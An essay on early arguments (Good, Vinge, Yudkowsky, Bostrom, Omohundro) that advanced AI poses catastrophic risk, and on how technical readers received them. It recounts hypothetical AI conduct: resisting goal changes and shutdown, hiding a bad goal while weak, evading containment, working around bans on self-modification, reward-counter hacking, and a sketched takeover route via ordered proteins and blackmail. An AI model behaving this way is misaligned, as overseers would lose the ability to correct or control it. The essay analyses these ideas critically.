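# Early arguments that advanced AI poses catastrophic risk, and how technical readers received them

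## Background: the authors, their readers and the AI of the 2000s

Between 2000 and 2008 a few writers argued that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could destroy humanity even if nobody who built or used it wanted that. The machine they described would do this by pursuing a goal that its programmers got wrong, not out of hatred or revolt. It would be far better than people at achieving its goals, and it could put the matter and energy people depend on to other uses. Three writers developed most of the argument: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher; Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who moved from Yale to Oxford in these years; and Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist.

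Most people who heard the argument ignored it. The programmers, mathematicians, AI researchers and donors who responded disagreed on four questions: whether an AI would improve itself suddenly, whether a machine clever enough to be dangerous would still pursue the wrong goal, whether it would act in the world or only compute answers for people to use, and whether anyone could usefully study the problem before such machines existed.

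Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people can do. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) did not count IBM's Deep Blue as a superintelligence, because it was good at only one thing, even though it had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community as a whole.

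### Good, Vinge and Joy

Irving John Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, published the central idea in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and the "intelligence explosion" that followed would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

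Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good valued the machine at a million Keyneses, though he was unsure whether the value was positive or negative and allowed that the human race might become redundant. B. V. Bowden, an early sceptic, had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. The paper gives no reason for the factor of two, and forty years later people were still disputing how far apart the two machines are.

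Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He used "singularity" for the point at which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge thought that Good had recognized the runaway growth in machine intelligence but passed over its worst consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

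Vinge then considered two safeguards and rejected both. The first was to lock the machine up and let it communicate only through a narrow channel. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. The second safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the dangerous ones. He named physical extinction as one possible outcome. He also allowed that such machines might never be built, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed and hardware never catches up.

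The worry reached a much larger public in April 2000, when *Wired* printed Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was plainly not hostile to computers. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves, so that one robot could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought small groups could build such things because doing so would require only knowledge. Joy thought intelligent robots possible by 2030 and proposed "relinquishment", the complete abandonment of certain lines of research.

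Joy's essay matters here more for its audience than for the mechanism it describes. Robots displace people through economic competition, or people come to depend on machines they can no longer switch off. Neither scenario involves a badly specified goal. A blogger recalled in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) that Joy "took a terrible beating" for the essay.

Unlike Joy, the writers of the 2000s who warned about advanced AI wanted it built. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) replied to Joy that a well-designed AI could bring benefits as large as the dangers. They argued that these benefits, and the advantage AI would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, since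 it could then help with other dangers such as nanotechnological war.

### The texts of 2001 to 2008

Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that began in 2000 and has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. It was a small outfit. Its own overview of 2010 conceded that it could not carry out all the research it thought necessary and hoped to "get the ball rolling". Five texts carry most of the argument:

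- 2001: Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* introduced "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals lead it to actions that are good for people, and spent nearly a book's length on how to design one.
- 2002: Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" on the list.
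- 2003: Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* supplied the example that stuck, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.
- 2006, in print 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter (2006) for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, under the title *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, explained why people misjudge AI and how a well-meant project could end in disaster.
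- 2008: Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* argued that capable AI systems with harmless goals would still develop harmful tendencies unless their designers took care to counteract them.

The literature on AI risk was thin. Yudkowsky wrote that there were no major works on the subject to cite as of January 2006. This was slightly unfair to Bostrom, who had discussed it in two papers, but only briefly. His 2002 paper gives badly programmed superintelligence one paragraph in a list of sudden extinctions, ranked roughly by probability. It comes fourth, after the malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. His 2003 paper is six pages long.

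An AI researcher who kept up with the field's main journals and meetings would have come across none of these texts. The Institute published the first one itself. Bostrom's 2002 paper was peer reviewed, but it appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which few AI researchers read. The others came out in the proceedings of a cybernetics institute, an edited book about global disasters, and the proceedings of a new conference.

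### Utility functions

The texts describe a machine that has a goal and chooses actions to reach it. To make "has a goal" precise, Omohundro borrowed a device from economics. A utility function, as Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained it, is a rule that attaches a number to every outcome according to how desirable it is. Actions have uncertain outcomes, so the agent (a system that chooses actions and carries them out to reach a goal) weighs each number by its probability and adds up the results. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

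EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total, its expected utility.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels, and its programmers give it 10 points for arriving on time, 6 for arriving late and −20 for getting stuck in mud. The road always makes it late, so the road scores 6. A short cut across a garden gets it there on time in 80% of cases and leaves it stuck in the other 20%, so the short cut scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and the robot takes the road. If the programmers decide that mud is only a nuisance and change −20 to −5, the short cut scores 7, and the robot goes through the garden, although it is no more or less clever than before. If the garden has flowers and the programmers gave no score for trampling them, the flowers don't affect the choice.

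Nobody supposed that people are utility maximisers. Bostrom doubted that humans even have an identifiable top goal, and he limited part of his argument to machines with a clearly defined one. Omohundro made the bolder claim that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would become a utility maximiser, whatever design its builders had started from. It matters a good deal which of them was right, because a system that only loosely resembles a utility maximiser might not behave like one.

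### AI around 2006

The programs that readers of these texts knew each did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In October 2005 a car from Stanford drove itself 132 miles through the Mojave Desert, but driving was all it could do. No program could hold an open-ended conversation or read a page of ordinary prose and discuss it sensibly. Programmers generally had to build a new system for each new task.

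The field also had a history of overoptimistic predictions. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, had hoped for significant advances from one summer's work. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Even Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's jibe that enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years. A reader in 2006 had decent grounds for being unconcerned, and Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI and that researchers had repeatedly found the problem harder than they expected. They answered that past failures do not guarantee future ones, and pointed to larger datasets, better algorithms and cheaper computing.

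Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the broken promises. He argued that researchers had made them because people easily come to believe they understand a design when they do not. Difficulty alone could not explain AI's record. Building a star out of hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers are not known for promising to build stars and failing. Researchers who had been wrong about whether their programs were intelligent could later be just as wrong about whether their programs were friendly.

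Today's AI grew out of two techniques from this period, neural networks and reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. A training procedure runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are right, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts to score higher next time. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined the two in a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of strong human players. In 2006 this was still an impressive exception, and neural networks were out of fashion.

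In his 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does. Yudkowsky scorned researchers who had thought that a layered network would turn out "intelligent", and compared their hopes to alchemy. Good's guess has held up much better on that point, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are enormous neural networks. Omohundro took no position on which design would succeed, and meant his argument to hold for any system that acts to reach a goal, whether it used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

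### Where people read and argued

For the first few years the discussion took place on mailing lists. The questions and answers at the back of *Creating Friendly AI* are based on objections that Yudkowsky had often heard there, so readers were pushing back well before 2001. The main venues were SL4, which Yudkowsky had started for people already comfortable with the idea of superintelligence, and the list of the extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. In *Two draft papers*, an email of 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) sent a draft of the risk chapter to both lists, to one for people trying to build AGI, and to several others. Yudkowsky asked readers to report any gross mistakes and told them to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to the new chapter, so it is fairer to judge Yudkowsky's case by the chapter.

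The circle was small, and its members read one another's work even when they disagreed. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, had called Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard all commented on the 2006 draft, and all three disagreed with Yudkowsky in public on important points.

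Blogs brought the arguments about AI risk to a wider audience. In late 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays moved to LessWrong, a new site where readers could also publish posts and vote on them. Most of his essays are about probability, evidence and self-deception, because he had found it hard to interest people in the AI problem directly and decided to teach the groundwork first. Many programmers and mathematicians had therefore been reading Yudkowsky for months, and already trusted him on other subjects, when they came to the argument about AI.

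People could also meet the authors in person. The Singularity Institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006, and Omohundro spoke at the second, in San Francisco. A more technical audience gathered at the University of Memphis in March 2008 for the first conference on AGI, whose proceedings included Omohundro's paper. At the workshop that followed, Omohundro had ten minutes to tell AGI builders that all the systems they had been presenting would resist being switched off if they became powerful enough, unless someone designed them very carefully. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled expecting audiences in those years to agree that this was a problem and start work on safe designs, but at some lectures people stood up, red in the face, and shouted.

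## The argument that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom set the argument out as a list of premises, and no single text contains all of it. Bostrom's two papers, Yudkowsky's chapter and Yudkowsky's blog posts together give the following:

1. An AI need not want what people want. Minds can differ from one another far more than human minds do, and intelligence does not by itself bring human motives with it.
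2. Intelligence gave humans their power over other species, so an AI far more intelligent than people could overpower them.
3. The people who build the AI could easily give it the wrong goal, even with the best intentions.
4. A goal that is nearly right may still be disastrous, because human values have many parts and leaving out one of them can spoil the result.
5. Once the AI is cleverer than its makers, they will not be able to correct it.

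The argument's conclusion is that a powerful AI built before anyone knows how to give it the right goal will probably kill everyone or permanently ruin the future, though nobody intended either.

The authors gave real arguments for some of these claims, but little more than a memorable example for others.

### Why an AI would not be a kind of person

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) contains the final version of Yudkowsky's chapter, which takes its first argument from evolutionary biology. If an organ needs ten genes to work, and half the animals in a species carry each gene, independently of the others, the chance that one animal carries all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Even if nine animals in ten carried each gene, only about a third would have a working organ. A gene that helps only alongside another therefore gives little advantage until the other is common.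 So evolution builds complicated organs step by step, and each step has to spread through nearly the whole species before the next one becomes useful. Simpler traits can still vary, so one robin may have smoother feathers than another even though both have wings.

Brains are complicated, so people are much more alike than they notice. In every known culture, people feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show these emotions with the same facial expressions. The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other humans, and they evolved to predict them by imagining themselves in their place. Yudkowsky argued that people do the same with things that are not human, usually without noticing.

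His evidence was a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described someone who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Barrett and Keil gave another group the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. These subjects made the same mistake, though less often.

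Yudkowsky's other example was the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist did not ask why a giant insect would find her attractive. In a passage left out of the printed version, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined the artist replying that the aliens, once they had met human women and noticed their soft skin, would re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want different tastes. The same answer applies to anyone who expects a sufficiently clever AI to think things over and adopt human values.

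In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) later called the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom says the paper argues for it only briefly.

Yudkowsky argued well that human minds are similar to one another, but he relied mostly on an image to show that machine minds could vary widely. He asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humanity as a tiny circle in one corner, and remarked that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. That may be true, but engineers do not choose designs at random from the whole map, and they might choose ones close to the human circle.

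The variety of possible minds means that nobody should assume an AI will be friendly without a specific reason, but it doesn't show that an AI would be hostile. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building bridges. Most ways of nailing beams together would not hold up a lorry, but this doesn't trouble engineers, because they need to find only one design that will and have a theory for finding it. In 2006 nobody had a theory from which to derive a specific reason to expect a friendly AI. Yudkowsky urged readers not to start thinking up reasons of their own, as biologists before the 1960s had done with natural selection. Those biologists expected it to produce results they found pleasant and came up with elaborate explanations of why it would, but they were wrong.

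### Intelligence as the source of human power

Yudkowsky thought people underrated intelligence because the word made them think of Einstein, when they should have been comparing humans with mice. On a scale from amoebas to humans, the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny. Humans needed intelligence to invent guns and money, which a reader thinking of professors might consider more powerful than intelligence. Humans had poor claws, poor teeth and no armour, but they beat lions and wolves by inventing things those animals could not have anticipated. Yudkowsky also counted persuasion and long-term planning as intelligence, so the machine he had in mind would be good at dealing with people as well as at problems like chess.

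He gave a physical reason for thinking that machines would not stop at the human level. The fastest neurons fire only about 1,000 times a second, and nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 150 metres a second, about a two-millionth of the speed of light. A brain that runs a million times faster is physically possible, and it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

An obvious objection is that a fast thinker still has to wait for slow human hands. Yudkowsky answered with a scene much like Vinge's locked house: a human civilisation that can touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that creep along at microns per second. Its people would devote themselves to finding the shortest route to faster arms. For an AI he sketched one such route:

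- It works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes.
- It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order.
- It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that come back.
- The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones.

Yudkowsky estimated that the whole process would take about a week. He admitted that he had made up the scenario, and he had already warned that each extra detail makes a story less probable, even as readers find it more believable. But he claimed that a mind with more than 19,000 years of thinking time in that week would find some way to do it, perhaps a better one.

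The comparison between species shows that a difference in intelligence can decide which animal dominates the planet, but it doesn't show how much power a further increase would bring. A person alone in a forest, with no tools, teachers or neighbours, has a human brain and still does badly against wolves. Much of the power Yudkowsky attributed to intelligence may come from language, large populations and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. But an AI could also read that knowledge, so this objection limits the argument without defeating it.

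### Two ways of getting the goal wrong

Power alone does not make a machine dangerous, and Yudkowsky sharply criticised people who argued as if it did. He called their mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. Someone who opposes AI because it could wipe out humanity and someone who favours it because it could cure diseases both make this mistake, because they consider what the machine could do without asking what it would try to do.

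To avoid treating the machine as a person, Yudkowsky described it as an optimisation process, a system that steers the world towards a small set of outcomes out of a vast number of possible ones. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but knows the drive will end at the airport. Similarly, the makers of a very capable AI could not foresee its actions, since anyone who could foresee every move of a better chess player would be just as good at chess. They could predict the outcome only if they knew the AI's target.

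Yudkowsky saw two ways programmers might get the target wrong. In a philosophical failure, they choose the wrong goal, so even complete success would help nobody. His example was a team that programs an AI to bring about communism, though he said libertarianism or any other favourite system would do as well. He pointed out that the first communists were mostly idealists who had not seen what would happen in the Soviet Union. They judged that it would be an improvement if people were happier and worked less, but their factual belief that communism would achieve this was false.

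An AI can correct its makers' factual errors. If Charles Babbage had somehow built an AGI before Copernicus, it could still have found out that the Earth goes round the Sun, provided its programmers understood how to reason from evidence. But new evidence would not help the communist AI, because its makers have turned a means, collective ownership, into an end. In the formula for expected utility, evidence changes the probabilities, *P*, but not the values, *U*. If *U* assigns value to collective ownership itself, discovering that it makes people miserable gives the machine no reason to stop pursuing it.

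In a technical failure, the goal system runs exactly as the programmers wrote it but does not do what they believe it does. Yudkowsky's examples were a neural network that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks, and an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. He argued that such failures are to be expected because more than one rule can fit the same training examples. A test on similar examples will not reveal which rule the machine has learned, and the difference shows only when circumstances change.

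In the first of two much shorter examples, Bostrom imagined that someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Bostrom described the mistake as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. People want the answer for another reason, such as building a better bridge or the pleasure of knowing it, and they would not give their lives for it. The machine's only goal is to find the answer.

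A year later, Bostrom introduced the paperclip maker to show that a machine's motives need not resemble ours. Its one goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Further on, he used it again as an example of what could result if a well-meaning team made a big mistake. This time it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. He never said what sort of mistake would lead a team with philanthropic aims to build such a machine. The example vividly illustrates what a wrong goal would mean, but it gives no evidence about how likely one is.

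Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect mistakes but did not estimate how likely they were. Researchers might reach AI by combining methods that work without deeply understanding why the combination works. He argued that cheaper computing makes this easier, because people with more computing power need less understanding. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. He also proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

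He also pointed out that the field had never treated the goal as part of the problem. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement among its topics but did not mention safety, even to dismiss it. His nightmare was that the field would perfect powerful techniques that could produce AI but not friendly AI, so that anyone who wanted friendly AI would have to redo thirty years of work.

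### Why a nearly right goal might not be enough

The chapter contains little about human values. Yudkowsky wrote about them in blog posts, beginning in November 2007 with one about wishes. He imagined a device that grants a wish by resetting time repeatedly until the desired outcome happens. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from the middle of it. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the sky. The device, which has no mind and bears her no malice, has done exactly what you specified.

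You could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, or at the cost of other people's lives. Firefighters who hear a shout for help don't need these conditions, because they already care about what the person shouting leaves unsaid. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it already shares the wisher's values.

A utility maximiser is worse than a careless helper because it gains nothing by using its limited matter, energy and time on things that do not increase its utility, like the flowers in the parcel robot's way. If people need something its utility function omits, they will get it only by luck, or where it happens to be useful for something else.

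In January 2009 Yudkowsky went further and argued that human value is fragile as well as complicated. He thought there was more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, though he did not think this was true of every value. If he had to name the most important values, he would pick sympathy, boredom and consciousness, but he called the exercise a fool's errand. Without consciousness, the future might be full of activity that nobody experiences.

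Boredom is a surprising example, and its details are complicated. According to a summary of one of Yudkowsky's posts, which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* reposted for other LessWrong readers, people don't want to get bored with breathing, but they do want to get bored with one level of one video game, and changing the colour of some pixels should not make it count as a new game. A machine without this kind of boredom would explore for as long as exploring was useful, and then forever repeat the best thing it had found.

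Yudkowsky illustrated this premise more than he argued for it. He admitted that a proper defence would take him back through three-quarters of what he had written on the blog. In the comments, he rated the chance that evolved aliens would have something like pleasure and pain as high, something like boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For a typical paperclip maximiser, he lowered every rating except humour's, which was already low. One reader thanked him for the estimates but noted that the supporting arguments were missing. Hanson had read all the posts and still did not accept the conclusion. Other readers pointed out that the conclusion depends on a single system relentlessly maximising a single goal. If many systems with different goals had to compete and bargain, a mistake in one might matter much less.

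Bostrom thought people could avoid having to spell out their values in full by asking a superintelligence to work out what they would have wanted if they had thought for a very long time, with better memories and better minds. This would guard against careless wording, but the superintelligence would still need the goal of acting on the answer, and Bostrom warned its makers against complacency about getting that goal right. He also worried about a "false utopia", a future that people would approve of in advance but that turns out to have permanently lost something essential.

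### Why nobody could correct it later

Engineers usually make a machine safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. Bostrom argued that this method cannot work for anything that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a bad goal might show no sign of it while it was still weak. A weak AI that values smiling faces can get them only by doing useful work for people, so it behaves well. It behaves differently once it is strong enough to make the faces itself, and by then its programmers are no longer cleverer than it. They could change a weak AI's code without its consent, but a superintelligence might resist, and Yudkowsky expected it to succeed.

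The AI would resist having its goal changed because an agent judges every option, including a change of goal, by the goal it has now. If the paperclip maker expects to produce a billion paperclips as it is, but only a thousand if its programmers make it philanthropic, it will judge the change to be a calamity. Yudkowsky compared this with refusing a pill that would make him enjoy murder.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to reassure readers. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, just as a true friend would not want to become someone who harms you. His version applies only to machines with a clearly defined top goal. Yudkowsky used the reasoning against critics who thought Friendly AI was impossible because the machine could always rewrite its own code. An AI might still damage its goal by accident while rewriting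 itself, so he hoped it could check each change with formal proof, as engineers did for chips with 155 million transistors.

Yudkowsky told designers not to rely on containment if correction failed. He warned that a smarter machine might get around surveillance, threats of force or their control of a button that rewards it, and said they should assume it could read and change all of its own code. He thought the indispensable protection was an AI that does not want to do harm, and he regarded anything else as an extra precaution.

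This premise depends heavily on the assumption that AI will improve quickly. Programmers who watched an AI improve over twenty years would have many chances to notice a bad goal. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in intelligence was more likely than not, and compared it to a nuclear pile going critical, but he declined to give a precise probability. He granted that without a jump, people could fall back on making most AIs friendly and letting these keep the others in check. He defended planning for a jump by arguing that an AI designed to stay friendly under extreme conditions should also stay friendly under mild ones, as a bridge built for lorries will carry cars.

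If the jump did come, the first AI to make it might determine humanity's future. A hostile one could wipe out humanity, while a friendly one could stop any hostile AI that came later. Yudkowsky compared plans for dealing with this by how many people had to cooperate. He thought a worldwide renunciation of AI was hopeless, because one defector would defeat it. Laws needed only majority support, but they would take decades to win and would work only if no single AI could do catastrophic damage. He would not have relied on limits on supercomputers, since laptops would eventually be as powerful, but he would not have put much effort into fighting such limits either. The remaining option was for a small, well-funded group to solve the problem before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. The group would have to succeed at the first attempt, but he thought raising a hundred million dollars would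 be much easier than building a global political movement.

### Extinction without malice

Yudkowsky expected that an AI with the wrong goal and the means to rearrange matter quickly would not need robot armies. It would have no feelings about people, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". People would survive only if its goal specifically protected them. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still describes such an AI as indifferent to people. It rejects the ideas that the AI would hate people or misunderstand its instructions.

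Bostrom suspected that people find it hard to believe humanity could die out suddenly, with no warning and no successor, because that makes a poor film. Audiences have hardly ever seen such an ending, but they have often seen heroes fight off monsters and robots, so those stories feel more realistic. Yudkowsky agreed, noting that Goliath against David is a good story but Goliath against a fruit fly isn't. This may explain why people dismiss the scenario too quickly, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is true.

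Bostrom and Yudkowsky left partly unexplained why an AI with the wrong goal would destroy life on Earth. The paperclip example is easy to follow, because there is no upper limit to "as many as possible". But the calculator had only one problem to solve, and Bostrom did not explain why it needed the whole solar system. Yudkowsky presumed that a fast and powerful AI would look for ways to act on a large scale, whatever its goal. Neither had worked out in general why a machine with an ordinary goal would gather resources and defend itself. Omohundro addressed that question in a 2008 paper.

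## The argument that almost any goal leads an AI to protect itself and gather resources

Omohundro argued that some behaviour helps with almost any goal, even a harmless one. He called tendencies towards such behaviour "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His claim is about what happens by default, so a designer could remove one of the drives without refuting it.

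Omohundro used a chess robot as his example throughout. At the Memphis workshop, Ron Arkin had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he had discussed chess machines. Omohundro told them that chess machines could be dangerous too. Unlike Deep Blue, his robot knows about the world beyond the board, can act in it and can rewrite its own software. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later version of the argument, gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players.

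### From playing chess to maximising utility

If the robot finds a faster way to search chess positions, it does the work once and plays better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that subtly altered its goal would misdirect everything it did afterwards, so it also has a reason to study its own design before changing it. It should also write its goal out clearly. Its programmers may have buried the goal in complicated code, and future versions of the robot, which will make changes of their own, can serve that goal only if they know what it is.

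Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to stop an AI from improving itself. If programmers used the operating system to keep a robot from changing its own code, it would look for a way around the barrier. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden computations. He called self-improvement a force of nature and cited the $8 billion human self-improvement industry, though that is weak evidence about machines.

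An AI may also have reason not to improve itself, because doing so could change its goals. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI could not be sure a more capable successor would share its goals, so it would have the same reason to fear that successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. Omohundro's robot avoids this problem only if it understands itself well enough to check that a change would preserve its goals.

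Suppose the robot now has two goals, chess and checkers. It needs some way to decide how much chess to give up for a game of checkers, and a utility function provides one by putting both on a single scale. Omohundro argued that a robot whose preferences don't fit any such scale will waste resources, and he illustrated this with three cities. An agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Omohundro's agent only wastes time and energy driving around, but the loss is easier to see if it will pay $1 for each move it prefers:

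- It starts in Memphis with $100 and pays $1 to go to Chicago, which leaves $99.
- It prefers New York to Chicago, so it pays another $1 to go there, which leaves $98.
- It prefers Memphis to New York, so it pays a third dollar and arrives with $97.

The agent preferred every move it made, but it is back where it started and $3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has $1 left. No utility function describes these preferences, because it would have to satisfy U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis).

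Economists have studied more elaborate versions in which an opponent offers a series of bets that the victim gladly accepts one by one, but that together guarantee a loss. In business and in evolution, such weaknesses do harm only once a competitor has found them. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving machines to come closer to the economists' rational agent than any person or animal has.

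### What the expected utility theorem leaves open

The theorem behind this argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles, and it assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or finds them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
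- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.

If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, only choose as if it did. Later economists extended the result to agents that must form their own probabilities.

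The cities example violates transitivity, one of the theorem's four conditions. But the theorem doesn't show that any actual machine satisfies those conditions, and it places almost no limit on what the utility function rewards. An agent that circles the three cities until its money runs out might value driving itself. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, point out that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, though perhaps a very obscure one. To predict that a machine will grab resources, you also have to assume that its utility function is fairly simple and concerns the state of the world, as Omohundro does for his chess robot.

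Armstrong and colleagues gave several reasons why a machine with a weakness in principle might not rebuild itself to remove it. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing, so a real machine could only approximate the ideal and would get only part of the benefit. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't keep paying to trade in circles until they are bankrupt, and a machine that lost equally little might have little reason to change. Groups of agents might agree to remain a bit irrational to get along. An agent with many loosely organised goals might also see converting them into a utility function as dangerous, for the same reason that Yudkowsky feared a utility function with some human values missing.

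They concluded that an AI could almost certainly develop the drives, but that showing it very probably would requires further assumptions. Their main evidence was that many people turn down powerful careers or avoid becoming more rational. The Puritan minister John Cotton thought that learning made people fitter to serve Satan. A LessWrong reader replied that someone who sacrifices a little rationality for pleasure is giving up a means to get an end, as people do when they spend their earnings on a trip to Tahiti. This reply accounts for people who seek pleasure better than it accounts for Cotton's view.

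### Keeping the goal, staying on and acquiring resources

Once the robot has a utility function, it has reason to guard it, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker would. If someone tries to make the chess robot play checkers as well, it will resist, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

- The utility function may refer to itself. If it rewards the time during which the stored function has the value zero, the best thing the machine can do is overwrite it.
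- The function may take up so much storage that the machine gains by deleting parts it never expects to use.
- The machine may gain by adding a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and showing the new function to its rivals, who then have a reason not to attack.

Omohundro considered the first two cases unlikely in practice. He was more interested in the revenge case, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. In 2013 he added cases in which a machine accepts a new goal because the alternative is worse. A defeated military system would rather keep part of its goal than be destroyed, and a very poor machine might take money to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products.

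The robot must also avoid fooling itself. It has a counter that records how many games it has won. If its programmers told it to make that number as large as possible, it could stop playing and increase the number directly, like the laboratory rats that ignored food to press a lever wired to their pleasure centres. Omohundro proposed defining utility by what happens in the world, but his talk gave no method for making a machine's goal refer to the games rather than the counter.

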